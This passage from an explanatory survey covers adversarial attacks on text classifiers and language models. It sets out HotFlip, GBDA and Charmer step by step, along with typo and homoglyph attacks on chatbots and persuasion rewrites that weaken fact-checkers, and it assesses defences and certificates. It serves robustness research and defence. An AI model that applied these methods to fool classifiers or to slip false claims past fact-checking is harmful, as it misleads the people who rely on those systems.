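Letters and words can't change by small amounts as pixels can, so a gradient gives only a rough estimate of what an edit will do. Some attacks use that estimate to rank possible substitutions. Others optimize a mixture of words, which can change gradually, and convert it to text at the end.

### Estimating the effect of one substitution

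Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, developed the ranking method for a classifier that reads text one character at a time. The classifier represents each character as a list of zeros with a single 1 at that character's place in the alphabet. Replacing "a" with "b" therefore changes two numbers, from 1 to 0 for "a" and from 0 to 1 for "b". If g_a and g_b are the derivatives of the loss with respect to these numbers, the estimated change in the loss is

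g_b − g_a.

Suppose a news article contains the word "mood", and the gradient has the following invented values at two of its letters.

| Letter in the text | Value for that letter | Value for "n" | Value for "p" | Largest estimated increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "m" | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45 − 0.30 = 0.15 |
| "d" | −0.25 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.60 + 0.25 = 0.85 |

The attack would choose "moop". If the classifier gave the correct label a probability of 57%, its loss was 0.56. The estimated new loss is 1.41, which corresponds to a probability of 24%.

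The true loss may be quite different from the estimate, which assumes that the slope stays the same over the whole replacement. In an example from Ebrahimi and colleagues' paper, a classifier labelled an article about a South African township as world news with 57% confidence. Changing "mood" to "mooP" made it 95% confident that the article was about science and technology.

Testing every single-character substitution in a text of 200 characters, with an alphabet of 70, would take 13,800 queries. The estimate covers all of them with one forward and one backward pass, which together take about as much computation as three queries. To make several edits, HotFlip uses a beam search that keeps the ten most promising texts after each edit.

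By changing up to 10% of the characters, HotFlip fooled the classifier on more than 90% of news articles, even counting only errors made with at least 90% confidence. An attack that queried the classifier with random letter changes was much less effective. People's median accuracy fell only from 87.5% on the original articles to 85.7% on the altered ones.

The word-level version was far less successful, since gradients can't help much when strict constraints on meaning and grammar leave few words to choose from. It produced 41 adversarial film reviews, or 2% of those the classifier had labelled correctly.

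### Optimizing a mixture of words

Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, found a way to change text gradually. Their attack, GBDA, works as follows:

1. Give every position in the text a score for every token in the vocabulary. With 20 positions and 30,000 tokens, this makes 600,000 adjustable numbers.
2. Turn the scores at each position into probabilities.
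3. Give the model a weighted average of the token embeddings. If a position is 70% "good" and 30% "fine", the model receives 0.7 times the embedding of "good" plus 0.3 times that of "fine".
4. Calculate a loss that combines three things: how far the model is from making an error, how improbable a second language model finds the text, and how much the meaning has changed according to BERTScore.
5. Use the gradient to adjust the scores, and repeat.
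6. Draw real tokens from the final probabilities until one of the resulting texts fools the model.

An attack that works on a mixture might fail once each position has to be a single token. GBDA reduces this risk by adding random noise in step 2, which makes each mixture look more like a draw of one token.

GBDA lowered accuracy on news articles from 95.1% to 2.5% for BERT and from 94.8% to 6.6% for GPT-2, an early text-generating model. But the attack takes a lot of computation. *TextGrad* (2022), which introduced a related attack, lists GBDA's defaults as 100 rounds of ten samples. That makes 1,000 forward and backward passes, about as much computation as 3,000 queries, not counting the second language model.

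### Charmer, a search without gradients

Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, showed that an attack can do better without gradients. Their attack, Charmer, needs only the model's scores. To choose each edit, it goes through these steps:

1. Put a space in place of each character in turn, and into each gap between characters, and measure the loss every time.
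2. Keep the 20 positions where the space raised the loss most.
3. At each of these positions, try every character in the alphabet, as well as a deletion.
4. Make the edit with the highest loss. If the label hasn't changed, start again from the edited text.

The film-review sentences in their test had 214 such positions on average. With an alphabet of 60 characters, one edit would take 214 + 20 × 61 = 1,434 queries. A faster version that keeps only the best position would need 275.

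The table compares Charmer with other attacks on BERT. Each cell gives the success rate, the average number of character edits and the average time per text.

| Attack | Method | Film reviews | News articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | Letter edits, scores | 81.4%, 3.7, 0.2 s | 60.5%, 11.8, 0.8 s |
| Pruthi and colleagues | Letter edits, scores | 90.9%, 2.2, 4.9 s | 90.0%, 6.3, 49.5 s |
| TextFooler | Word substitution, scores | 95.2%, 17.2, 0.9 s | 79.0%, 53.2, 3.8 s |
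| GBDA | Token substitution, gradients | 83.4%, 12.2, 9.3 s | 42.1%, 17.8, 13.9 s |
| TextGrad | Token substitution, gradients | 94.0%, 21.6, 19.9 s | 85.9%, 55.4, 8.0 s |
| Charmer, fast version | Letter edits, scores | 100%, 1.7, 0.3 s | 95.9%, 4.9, 3.1 s |
| Charmer | Letter edits, scores | 100%, 1.5, 1.3 s | 98.5%, 3.7, 8.7 s |

Charmer had the highest success rate on all five tasks in the study. TextGrad also beat DeepWordBug's simpler letter edits on all five, but GBDA beat them on only three. Counting edits in characters favours letter attacks, since replacing one word can count as five or six edits, but this doesn't affect the success rates.

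GBDA's 42.1% on news articles in the later test is far below the 97% implied by Guo and colleagues' own results. Its altered texts were also closer to the originals, with an average similarity of 0.93, compared with 0.82 in the earlier test. It probably ran with a heavier penalty on changes in meaning, so the settings may partly explain the low figure. However, Abad Rocamora and colleagues also tried projected gradient steps in their own attack and found that they worked less well than the search.

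These results are dated, since they concern BERT and other models released before 2024. The newest model in the main comparison was Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters. On film reviews, the fast version of Charmer succeeded against it 95.5% of the time, TextFooler 85.8% and DeepWordBug 50.8%.

### Random and gradient-chosen tokens compared

*How Perturbations Propagate* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, September 2026) compares gradient-guided and random replacements at the same positions. The attack, a version of HotFlip, targeted random positions in Wikipedia passages. At each position, it used the gradient to shortlist 50 tokens, tested them all and kept the one that raised the loss most. The control put a random token from the whole vocabulary at each position the attack had changed.

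The table shows results for the smallest GPT-2 and the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. The loss is the average per token. The change in output is the edit distance, scaled from 0 to 1, between the texts the model generated from the original and altered passages.

| Model | Tokens attacked | Loss, random | Loss, HotFlip | Output change, random | Output change, HotFlip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 5% | 4.81 | 5.38 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
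| GPT-2 | 30% | 8.52 | 11.03 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5 | 5% | 3.92 | 4.48 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| Qwen2.5 | 30% | 8.61 | 9.80 | 0.57 | 0.62 |

HotFlip did more damage than random tokens on all six models in the study, at both rates. At the 5% rate, random tokens raised GPT-2's loss by 0.89 and HotFlip's tokens raised it by 1.46, from a baseline of 3.92 on the unaltered passages.

The loss probably exaggerates the advantage. It appears to include the substituted tokens, so an attack can raise it by picking tokens to which the model assigns low probability in that position. The change in output doesn't have this problem, and by that measure the gap is much smaller at the 30% rate. Neither attack tries to preserve meaning, so the test measures disruption rather than errors on valid inputs.

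The gradient was also poor at picking the single best token. With only one candidate on the shortlist, GPT-2's loss at the 30% rate was 8.91, not far above the 8.52 for random tokens. With 100 candidates, it reached 11.65. Most of the gain therefore came from testing the candidates on the model. Chan and colleagues didn't test a shortlist of random tokens, so we can't tell how much the gradient's choice of candidates contributed to that gain.

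They also compared the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next, but only for GPT-2 at the 30% rate. HotFlip's texts produced hidden states that were less similar to the original text's than those produced by random tokens. HotFlip's hidden states also seemed to vary in more independent directions. Its chosen tokens therefore disrupted the model's internal processing, as well as its output, more than random tokens did, even though both attacks changed the same positions.

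A blind rule can still do more damage than a gradient-guided attack if it affects more of the text. When Chan and colleagues replaced 5% of GPT-2's input characters with neighbouring keys, the output changed by 0.51, twice as much as when HotFlip attacked 5% of the tokens. But changing 5% of characters affects about 23% of five-letter words, so the two 5% rates aren't equivalent.

### What typing errors do to newer models

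Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, tested 18 open models with up to 13 billion parameters in 12 languages. Their rule imitates real typing errors. It picks long words more often than short ones, replaces letters with those on neighbouring keys, and swaps two letters only if a typist would type them with different hands. It leaves numbers alone to avoid changing the questions.

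The table shows how much the models' average scores fell, relative to their scores on clean text, when the rule put typos in 10% of the words. The tasks were reading comprehension, general knowledge, arithmetic, translation and judging how two sentences relate. All the models had been trained to follow instructions.

| Family | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (1, 4 and 12 billion parameters) | 9.9% | 5.7% | 3.7% |
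| OLMo 2 (1, 7 and 13 billion) | 9.5% | 7.9% | 4.3% |
| Qwen3 (1.7, 4 and 8 billion) | 5.7% | 8.2% | 5.7% |

Larger models' scores tended to fall less, though not in the Qwen family. The change in scores also varied by language. The Gemma models' scores fell by 11.9% in Russian but rose by 2.0% in English, and the Qwen models' scores fell by 17.5% in Bengali and 5.6% in English.

Typos reduced accuracy on arithmetic problems more than on most tasks. With typos in 40% of the words, the instruction-trained Gemma models' accuracy on these problems fell from about 48% to 33%. Qwen3's accuracy on recent competition mathematics also generally declined as the number of typos increased.

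More realistic typos reduced accuracy less. Zhao and colleagues compared their keyboard-based rule with letter edits that ignore the keyboard and with misspellings from Wikipedia's edit history. With 40% of words altered, a 4-billion-parameter Gemma solved 42.7% of the arithmetic problems under the keyboard rule, 36.2% with the Wikipedia misspellings and 26.0% with the other letter edits. One explanation is that the model's training data contained many realistic typos. But if the edits that ignore the keyboard also altered numbers, they would have changed some of the problems.

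Training a model to follow instructions raised its scores without making it more resistant to typos. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Really Robust to Word-Level Perturbations?*, tested models on open-ended questions with altered words and found that robustness tended to decrease with this kind of training. They scored the answers with reward models, which are trained to judge the quality of a response.

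In Japanese, a single typing error can have larger effects. Many people type the sounds in Latin letters, and software converts them into Japanese characters. Someone who means to type "sanka" (participation) but types "sanak" gets a meaningless string. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors*, Mibayashi and Ohshima (2026) applied five rules of this kind to 384 multiple-choice questions. The table gives the average accuracy of 11 models with 0.5 to 20 billion parameters.

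| Change to the question | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 60.9% |
| Two keys in the wrong order | 56.2% |
| One wrong key | 54.2% |
| Wrong word with the same pronunciation | 60.5% |
| English word typed in Japanese mode | 60.9% |
| Wide versions of Latin letters and digits | 61.0% |

The first two errors also affected the stronger models. On common-sense questions, the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B fell from 94.5% to 78.1% with keys in the wrong order and to 79.7% with a wrong key.

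The other three rules may look harmless partly because they seldom apply. They need Latin letters, digits or words from a short list of homophones, which many questions don't contain. On the common-sense questions, one model had the same accuracy, 94.5%, with no change and under all three of these rules.

### Many look-alikes fail, but a few chosen ones succeed

Alexander, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems*, wanted to stop students from pasting homework into chatbots. Freely replacing characters with look-alikes didn't work. ChatGPT and Gemini answered a well-known question about irrational numbers even after the attack had changed nearly every character and made the text hard for people to read. The models also restored the word "rational" when the researchers deleted it from that question. They seem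 to recognize textbook questions and fill in what is missing.

The attack that succeeded exploits this tendency. It changes a detail of the textbook version, such as a number, and writes the new detail with a look-alike character that people can read but the model can't identify when asked. In a puzzle about an 8-gallon jug, for example, the attack replaced the 8 with a character that looks like a 6. A person would read "6-gallon", but Gemini solved the familiar puzzle with 8 gallons.

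Alexander and colleagues report fooling both models on all 69 test questions. They needed an average of 1.5 attempts for ChatGPT and 1.7 for Gemini, with about three altered characters per attempt. Using more look-alikes sometimes made the attack weaker. When a look-alike of 7 replaced all four 1s in a sum of fractions, ChatGPT read each one as π and solved the rest of the problem correctly. When it replaced only one, ChatGPT took it for a 1 and solved the wrong problem.

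These successes aren't directly comparable with those of an attack that keeps the question the same, because changing 8 to 6 changes the correct answer. Asking the new question with an ordinary 6 would be a good control, but Alexander and colleagues don't report one. At least one attempt involved no altered characters, so rewording the question may sometimes have been enough. The attack is also more than a fixed rule, because a person uses the model's answers to choose the characters and tries again after a failure.

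### Rules against rewrites in fact checking

*LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems* compares simple rules with a learned attack on the same claims. The target systems label each claim as true or false, and in the main test they are given the relevant evidence from Wikipedia. The claims come from two collections, FEVER (6,666 short claims) and FEVEROUS (7,389 longer ones).

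The synonym rule replaces about 10% of eligible words using WordNet. The word-swap rule swaps one pair of words for every ten words in the claim, and always at least one pair. The typo rule edits letters in about 10% of the words.

In the learned attack, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters is told to rewrite the claim using one of 15 persuasion techniques, such as slogans, appeals to popularity and vague wording, without changing the facts. A blind attacker picks the technique at random, while a stronger attacker tries all 15 and keeps the rewrite that makes the system most confident in the wrong label. Qwen2.5 also writes neutral paraphrases and informal versions for comparison.

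The table gives the accuracy of two of the three systems in the study.

| Attack | RoBERTa, FEVER | RoBERTa, FEVEROUS | Llama 3, FEVER | Llama 3, FEVEROUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.3% | 89.4% | 90.3% | 85.0% |
| Synonyms | 84.5% | 85.7% | 81.5% | 82.1% |
| Typos | 86.9% | 87.7% | 84.7% | 82.9% |
| Word swaps | 92.9% | 89.4% | 86.7% | 84.2% |
| Neutral paraphrase | 91.2% | 88.2% | 86.7% | 83.8% |
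| Informal version | 90.1% | 87.5% | 87.3% | 84.2% |
| Persuasion, random technique | 76.4% | 72.6% | 76.1% | 76.5% |
| Persuasion, worst of 15 | 16.4% | 25.0% | 12.7% | 35.4% |

For RoBERTa on FEVER, synonyms lowered accuracy by 9.8 percentage points, typos by 7.4 and word swaps by 1.4. A persuasive rewrite using a random technique lowered it by 17.9 points, and the most damaging of 15 lowered it by 77.9. Mistral, the third system, gave similar results, as did a version of Llama 3 that was not trained on these collections. That version's accuracy on FEVER fell from 89.3% to 77.1% with a random technique and to 15.3% with the most damaging one.

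Random techniques made RoBERTa reject 39% of the true FEVER claims it had previously accepted, but accept only 7% of the false claims it had previously rejected. Someone trying to get false claims past a fact checker would therefore gain little from them. Vague wording worked best for this, succeeding 38% of the time. One rewrite changed "50 days" to "approximately one and a half months", which makes it harder to see that the evidence contradicts the claim.

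In practice, a system also has to find the evidence. On FEVER, with a search engine that matches words, typos lowered the share of relevant evidence found in the first five results by 11 percentage points, and random persuasive rewrites lowered it by 17. With a search model that compares embeddings, the rewrites lowered it by only 8 points, about as much as the strongest rule did.

### Do the rewrites preserve the claim?

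In the manual check, about 90% of the rewrites kept their original verdict, and most of the other 9.8% became impossible to verify from the evidence. The systems had no option to answer that the evidence was insufficient, so "false" may have been a reasonable answer to some true claims that had become too vague to verify.

In the worst case for the learned attack, every invalid rewrite turned a correct answer into an apparent error. On FEVER, this would account for 9.8 of RoBERTa's 17.9-point drop under random techniques, leaving 8.1 points. That is slightly less than the synonym rule's 9.8-point drop, but nobody checked the synonyms in this study. In the RobTest ratings, people accepted only about a third of the successful synonym attacks that changed 10% of the words. If the same share were valid here, the synonym rule's valid drop would be about 3 points, and the learned attack would still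 cause the larger drop.

Invalid rewrites are a bigger problem for the worst-of-15 results. If each rewrite independently has a 9.8% chance of being invalid, the chance that at least one of 15 is invalid is

1 − 0.902¹⁵ ≈ 0.79.

The attacker picks the rewrite that most favours the wrong label, and that rewrite may often no longer support the right label. The near-total drop in accuracy is therefore probably exaggerated, but we can't tell by how much without checking the chosen rewrites.

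### A wider range or a better choice?

A learned attack can beat a rule by making changes the rule can't, or by choosing better among the available changes. In the fact-checking study, the rules and the random persuasion techniques were each applied once, without feedback from the system. The difference in their results (8.1 points between persuasion and synonyms for RoBERTa on FEVER) therefore comes mainly from the kinds of change they can make.

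Neutral paraphrases from a language model did less damage than synonym swaps, so using a language model doesn't by itself make an attack stronger. The persuasive rewrites were more effective because they changed the emphasis and precision of a claim, which an ordinary synonym rule can do only by chance.

Choosing the worst of 15 rewrites lowered accuracy by a further 60 points. This seems to show that choice matters far more than range, but the rules never had 15 tries. If the synonym rule's errors were independent from one try to the next, 15 tries would lower RoBERTa's accuracy to about

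94.3% × (84.5 / 94.3)¹⁵ ≈ 18%,

close to the 16.4% for persuasion. Errors on the same claim tend to cluster, however, so the real figure would probably be higher. For persuasion, the same calculation predicts 4%, well below the measured 16.4%. A fair comparison would give both attacks the same number of queries and check the validity of the versions they choose.

The same distinction matters for chat model safeguards, because a defence that blocks a fixed list of attacks may still fail against an attacker who adapts to it.

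Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested Charmer on BERT under Pruthi and colleagues' limits on which letters may change, with only lowercase English letters and at most one edit per word. Its success rate on film reviews fell from 100% to 96.7%, while Pruthi and colleagues' own attack reached 90.9%. On this task, choosing letter edits better seems to have contributed more than having a wider range to choose from, though Charmer could still try some substitutions that the older attack couldn't.

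## Does training against rules protect a model from stronger attacks?

Developers have four main ways to protect a model from rule-based changes. They can clean the input before the model reads it, train the model on randomly altered inputs, train it on the most harmful of several altered versions of each input, or calculate a limit on how much a fixed set of changes can affect the output. These defences can work well against the changes their designers expected, but an attacker may use other changes or search more thoroughly among the same ones.

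### Cleaning the text first

A simple cleaner replaces look-alike characters with ordinary letters. This stopped nearly all of Creanga and Dinu's homoglyph attacks, but it can't repair a typo. For typos, Pruthi and colleagues put a small word-recognition network in front of the classifier. It works as follows:

1. Describe each word by its first letter, its last letter and an unordered count of the letters between them.
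2. Use this description and the surrounding words to guess the intended word from a list of 10,000.
3. If the network doesn't recognize the word, pass it on unchanged, replace it with a neutral word such as "a", or ask a second network with a list of about 78,000 words.
4. Give the corrected text to the classifier.

The first step ignores the order of the inner letters, so swapping them has no effect, and the recognizer can't distinguish "beuatiful" from "beautiful".

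The table shows BERT's accuracy on film reviews when an attacker searches through swaps, deletions, insertions and keyboard slips for one that changes the predicted label. For the adversarial training in the third row, Pruthi and colleagues repeatedly found typos that fooled the current model and added reviews containing them to its training data.

| Defence | No attack | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|---|
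| None | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
| Training on random typos | 90.2% | 41.0% | 15.8% |
| Adversarial training | 89.6% | 47.0% | 20.2% |
| Ordinary spell checker | 89.0% | 67.0% | 55.0% |
| Recognizer, unknown words unchanged | 89.8% | 68.0% | 58.5% |
| Recognizer with second network | 89.3% | 73.0% | 67.5% |
| Recognizer with neutral word | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

Training BERT on random typos left it slightly more vulnerable to an attacker who searches for the most damaging typo. Pruthi and colleagues found that the retrained models handled the altered training texts well but failed when the attacker misspelled words they hadn't seen misspelled in training.

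The recognizer was most accurate with the second network, getting 6.9% of words wrong compared with 10.6% with the neutral word, but the neutral word protected BERT better. Pruthi and colleagues' explanation is that the neutral word let an attacker produce fewer different outputs from the recognizer. When they altered one word in every permitted way, the number of distinct inputs that reached BERT was 11% of the number of alterations with the neutral word, 15% with the second network, and 30% when the recognizer passed unknown words on unchanged.

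### When the attacker changes the edits

Pruthi and colleagues' attacker could edit only the inner letters of longer words. Abad Rocamora and colleagues used their Charmer attack, with up to ten edits per text, to test how much the defence depends on such limits. They also tested a 2020 defence by Jones and colleagues, which gives the same code to words that typos could turn into one another, so many typos leave the classifier's input unchanged.

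The next table gives Charmer's success rates on film reviews. The middle rows each remove one limit and keep the other four.

| Limits on the attacker | Word recognizer | Shared codes |
|---|---|---|
| All five limits | 70.3% | 1.0% |
| May edit words of under four letters | 74.6% | 1.0% |
| May edit the same word twice | 74.1% | 5.5% |
| May edit last letters | 93.9% | 71.7% |
| May edit first letters | 98.6% | 88.9% |
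| May use more than lowercase English letters | 99.2% | 98.1% |
| No limits | 100% | 100% |

The shared codes stopped almost every attack under the original limits, but almost none once the attacker could use other characters. Real attackers have no reason to respect these limits. ROCKET, for example, breaks up words with spaces and symbols. The codes also reduced accuracy on unaltered reviews from 92.4% to 83.9%.

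In *Using Punctuation as an Adversarial Attack on Deep Learning Based NLP Systems* (2023), Formento, Foo and colleagues studied one such edit, which turns "without" into "withou't". Their main attack uses the model's scores to find important words and tries a punctuation mark at each position inside them. Apostrophes lowered BERT's accuracy on film reviews from 83.8% to 19.6%, and hyphens to 33.4%.

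A grammar checker gave some protection against the attack, although the paper's abstract concludes that grammar checking doesn't mitigate it. On film reviews, the checker raised accuracy under attack to 65.6% for apostrophes and 66.8% for hyphens. The benefit varied widely between tasks and models, so the defence is unreliable.

Removing all punctuation blocked the attack but lowered ordinary accuracy by 2.6 percentage points, or by 0.6 points after further training on text without punctuation. An attacker could still split a word with a plain space. Adversarial training raised accuracy under attack by 6.4 points for apostrophes and 7.4 for hyphens, much less than the grammar checker did.

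### Training on one kind of noise and testing on another

In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation* (2017), Belinkov and Bisk tested whether training a translation system on one kind of misspelling protects it from others. They altered the words in the training texts by a fixed rule, or replaced them with real errors from sources such as Wikipedia's edit history. The table shows BLEU scores for one French-to-English network. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a human one, on a scale from 0 to 100.

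| Trained on | Clean text | Two letters swapped | All letters scrambled | Keyboard slips | Real errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text | 42.5 | 10.5 | 1.7 | 8.3 | 17.4 |
| Two letters swapped | 39.0 | 42.6 | 2.7 | 4.9 | 16.4 |
| All letters scrambled | 39.5 | 39.5 | 39.7 | 3.1 | 16.6 |
| Keyboard slips | 38.5 | 10.6 | 1.1 | 38.9 | 16.9 |
| Real errors | 28.8 | 12.5 | 1.0 | 6.6 | 36.0 |
| Scrambling, slips and real errors | 37.0 | 36.9 | 36.6 | 35.3 | 31.8 |

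Training on scrambled words also protected the network from swaps, which are a milder form of scrambling, but training on swaps gave almost no protection from scrambling. Both made keyboard slips more harmful. Training on a mixture of noise types worked for every type in the mixture, but lowered the score on clean text by 5.5 points.

None of the artificial rules in the table helped with real errors. The network trained on real errors did much better, but the same misspellings could appear in its training and test texts, so it may have memorized some of them. Google's spell checker raised Google Translate's score on misspelled French from 16.7 to only 21.4, far below the 43.3 for clean text, and slightly lowered the score for Czech.

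The rules may have failed because they didn't resemble real mistakes. In a sample of about 40 German errors, Belinkov and Bisk found that 32% were missing letters and 34% came from the way words sound, and none of their rules imitated either kind. *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) added random deletions and insertions to the training noise and reported substantial gains on real errors, with little loss on clean text. Training on artificial typos can therefore protect a model against real ones if the two are similar enough.

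Training a model against typos doesn't seem to protect it from synonym substitutions. Abad Rocamora and colleagues found that training BERT against one-letter Charmer attacks cut those attacks' success rate from 64.0% to 20.3%. TextFooler, which replaces words, still succeeded 95.2% of the time, the same as before. Training against TextGrad's word substitutions cut TextFooler's success rate to 71.4%, while Charmer's rose slightly to 67.3%. That rise is smaller than the typical variation between training runs, so it isn't good evidence that the training made typos more harmful, but the training clearly gave no protection from them.

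These experiments are now mainly of historical interest, since they used BERT and older translation networks. Newer language models can handle many typos without special training, so these effect sizes probably don't apply to them. We would need a separate test to find out whether training a large language model against one rule protects it from others.

### A penalty for changing the answer

For images, training on rotations and shifts gives good protection from the same rotations and shifts, especially if each training step uses the worst of ten random settings. Yang and colleagues improved on this by also penalizing the network for giving different outputs for the original image x and its altered version x′. Training then minimizes

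L(f(x′), y) + λ · D(f(x), f(x′)).

L is the usual loss on the altered image, D measures how much the two sets of output probabilities differ, and λ is the penalty's weight. The table gives accuracy on unaltered images, then under the 775-setting grid. SVHN is a collection of photographed house numbers.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Random shifts only | 92.1%, 9.5% | 95.5%, 18.9% |
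| Random rotations and shifts | 89.9%, 58.3% | 94.0%, 82.6% |
| The same, with penalty | 89.5%, 73.2% | 96.2%, 90.9% |
| Worst of ten | 91.8%, 71.2% | 96.0%, 90.4% |
| Worst of ten, with penalty | 90.4%, 77.5% | 96.1%, 92.7% |

Training on a single random setting with the penalty slightly outperformed training on the worst of ten without it, and took much less computation. The penalty helps because it directly rewards the network for ignoring the rotation, whereas ordinary training rewards only a correct label. The results may be slightly optimistic because Yang and colleagues chose λ by its accuracy on the test grid.

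Gradients were also more useful in training than in testing. In their main CIFAR-10 comparison, the network with the highest grid accuracy, 78.9%, was trained with the penalty on images rotated and shifted using five gradient steps. Engstrom and colleagues had shown, however, that gradient steps are a poor way to find the worst rotation of a given image.

Yang and colleagues trained and tested on the same range of rotations and shifts. Their results show that a network can learn to withstand a thorough search within one rule, but not whether it would withstand another rule or PGD on pixels.

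### Resistance to gradient attacks doesn't cover every rule

Training against stronger attacks can also fail to protect a model from rule-based ones. After one network was trained on gradient-based attacks, Perlin noise still fooled it on about three quarters of the images it had classified correctly. Training an MNIST network against pixel attacks made it more vulnerable to rotations.

Kang and colleagues studied this more systematically on ImageNet photographs in 100 categories. They trained networks against PGD with different per-pixel limits, then tested them on six other kinds of attack, including warping, fog, snow and Gabor noise. For each kind, they added up a network's accuracy at six sizes of change and divided the total by the best accuracy that networks trained against that attack had reached. A score of 100 means a network did as well as those trained against the attack.

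| Limit per pixel in training (out of 255) | Accuracy, unaltered images | Score, same kind of attack | Average score, six other kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Some protection carried over to the other attacks, where the average score tripled from 14.0 to 42.3. But beyond a limit of 8, stronger training made the networks worse against those attacks, although at first it helped against PGD. Lower accuracy on unaltered images explains only part of this decline, because between limits of 4 and 32 that accuracy fell by 16% in relative terms, while the score on the other attacks fell by 25%.

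The choice of training attack also mattered. Networks trained against changes limited in total length, rather than per pixel, averaged 50.7 on the other six attacks. Kang and colleagues optimized even the fog and snow with gradients, so the scores measure transfer between kinds of change and don't show how the networks would perform against fixed rules.

### What a certificate covers

Every result so far comes from an attack, and a better attack might find more errors. A certificate proves by calculation that no change in a stated set can alter the label. *S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) proposes a method for word substitutions. Each word may stay the same or become one of up to eight neighbours within a distance of 0.5 in GloVe, a collection of word vectors. A 20-word sentence can have up to 9²⁰ versions (about 1.2 × 10¹⁹), far too many to test one by one.

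Suppose that F is one output of a network layer and that a substitution changes the jth input number by δⱼ. The output then changes by at most

Σ Mⱼ|δⱼ| + ½ Σ Tⱼₖ|δⱼ||δₖ|.

Mⱼ is an upper bound on how steeply the output can change with input j. Tⱼₖ is an upper bound on the curvature, or how fast that slope can change. The training adds both sets of bounds to the loss, which tends to keep them small. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) introduced an earlier method that penalized only the slope.

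For example, suppose two input numbers have slope limits of 2 and 1 and change by 0.1 and 0.2, and all curvature limits are 1. The first sum is 2 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.2 = 0.4, and the second part is ½ × (0.1 + 0.2)² = 0.045. If these limits apply to the final scores, each score can change by at most 0.445. A correct label that leads by 1 can therefore lose at most 0.89 of its lead. It stays ahead by at least 0.11, so no substitution within these limits can change the answer.

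The inequality is true, but the curvature term can't strengthen the guarantee. The slope limits already hold for every input, so the first sum is a valid limit by itself. In the example, the first sum alone would guarantee a lead of 0.2 instead of 0.11. Curvature would be useful if the first sum used the actual slope at the original text, which may be much smaller than the limit. Penalizing curvature may still improve training.

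A complete certificate must also track how changes pass through the rest of the network. The BiLSTM network reads the text word by word in both directions, but the method calculates the curvature limits only for the last step in each direction. A change to an earlier word passes through many other steps before reaching that one.

The paper's experiments don't report how many texts the method certifies. Its introduction gives a "certified robust accuracy" of 90.7%, but this is accuracy under the SememePSO attack (PSO). Accuracy under an attack is only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, not the lower bound that a certificate gives. The next table shows accuracy on unaltered texts, then accuracy under PSO, for film reviews (IMDB) and questions sorted by topic (Yahoo).

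| Training | CNN, IMDB | BiLSTM, IMDB | CNN, Yahoo | BiLSTM, Yahoo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.7%, 1.4% | 89.1%, 0.3% | 72.6%, 4.9% | 74.7%, 6.5% |
| Slope penalty | 90.2%, 84.3% | 89.6%, 84.3% | 72.8%, 67.3% | 73.0%, 68.6% |
| Slope and curvature | 79.4%, 92.3% | 88.4%, 92.4% | 63.3%, 90.7% | 66.4%, 89.8% |

Accuracy under attack can exceed ordinary accuracy because Bouri and colleagues attack only texts that the network first classified correctly. On Yahoo, the convolutional network (CNN) correctly classifies about 0.633 × 0.907, or 57%, of all texts under attack. The same calculation gives 49% for the slope penalty. But all the older methods in the study have lower accuracy under attack than on unaltered texts, as would be expected if their figures included texts misclassified from the start. In that case, the slope penalty's 67.3% on Yahoo would already be a share of all texts,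 and would be higher than the CNN's 57%.

A certificate for these substitutions would not cover typos, appended sentences or words outside the permitted neighbours. Bouri and colleagues leave deletions and other changes in length to future work. Their three test attacks also take substitutes from sources other than GloVe, so some probably fall outside the set the guarantee covers. That set may also include invalid changes, because words with opposite meanings often have similar vectors. A model would then have to keep its label even when the correct answer had changed.

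The method covers only two types of network, neither of which is a transformer. It also depends on smooth activation functions. In a convolutional network with piecewise-linear activations, the curvature is zero almost everywhere, so the penalty has no effect.

### What a passed test supports

A model that fails on a valid altered input isn't robust to that change, but a pass supports a claim of robustness only to the changes tried. If a review has 27 permitted letter swaps and an evaluator tries them all without finding an error, this proves that no permitted swap changes the model's label for that review. Testing a grid of rotations can't give such a proof, because it skips the angles between grid points.

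Random testing supports a weaker claim. If a model withstands 100 independent random variants of a text, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence only that its failure rate is below about 3%, because a model with a 3% failure rate would withstand all 100 about 5% of the time. After 1,000 variants without a failure, the limit falls to about 0.3%.

If developers trained the model on the same rule that the test uses, a pass shows that the training worked for that rule. To claim wider robustness, the evaluator needs tests with rules left out of training. Claims about ordinary users also require evidence that the rule produces errors like theirs, as Belinkov and Bisk's results show.

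An evaluator could reasonably write, "The model classified 85% of 1,000 film reviews correctly in all 100 attempts per review, with two random keyboard slips in each attempt." To claim that the model resists an attacker who sees its scores or gradients, the evaluator would have to run attacks that use that information or prove a bound that covers the changes such an attacker can make.
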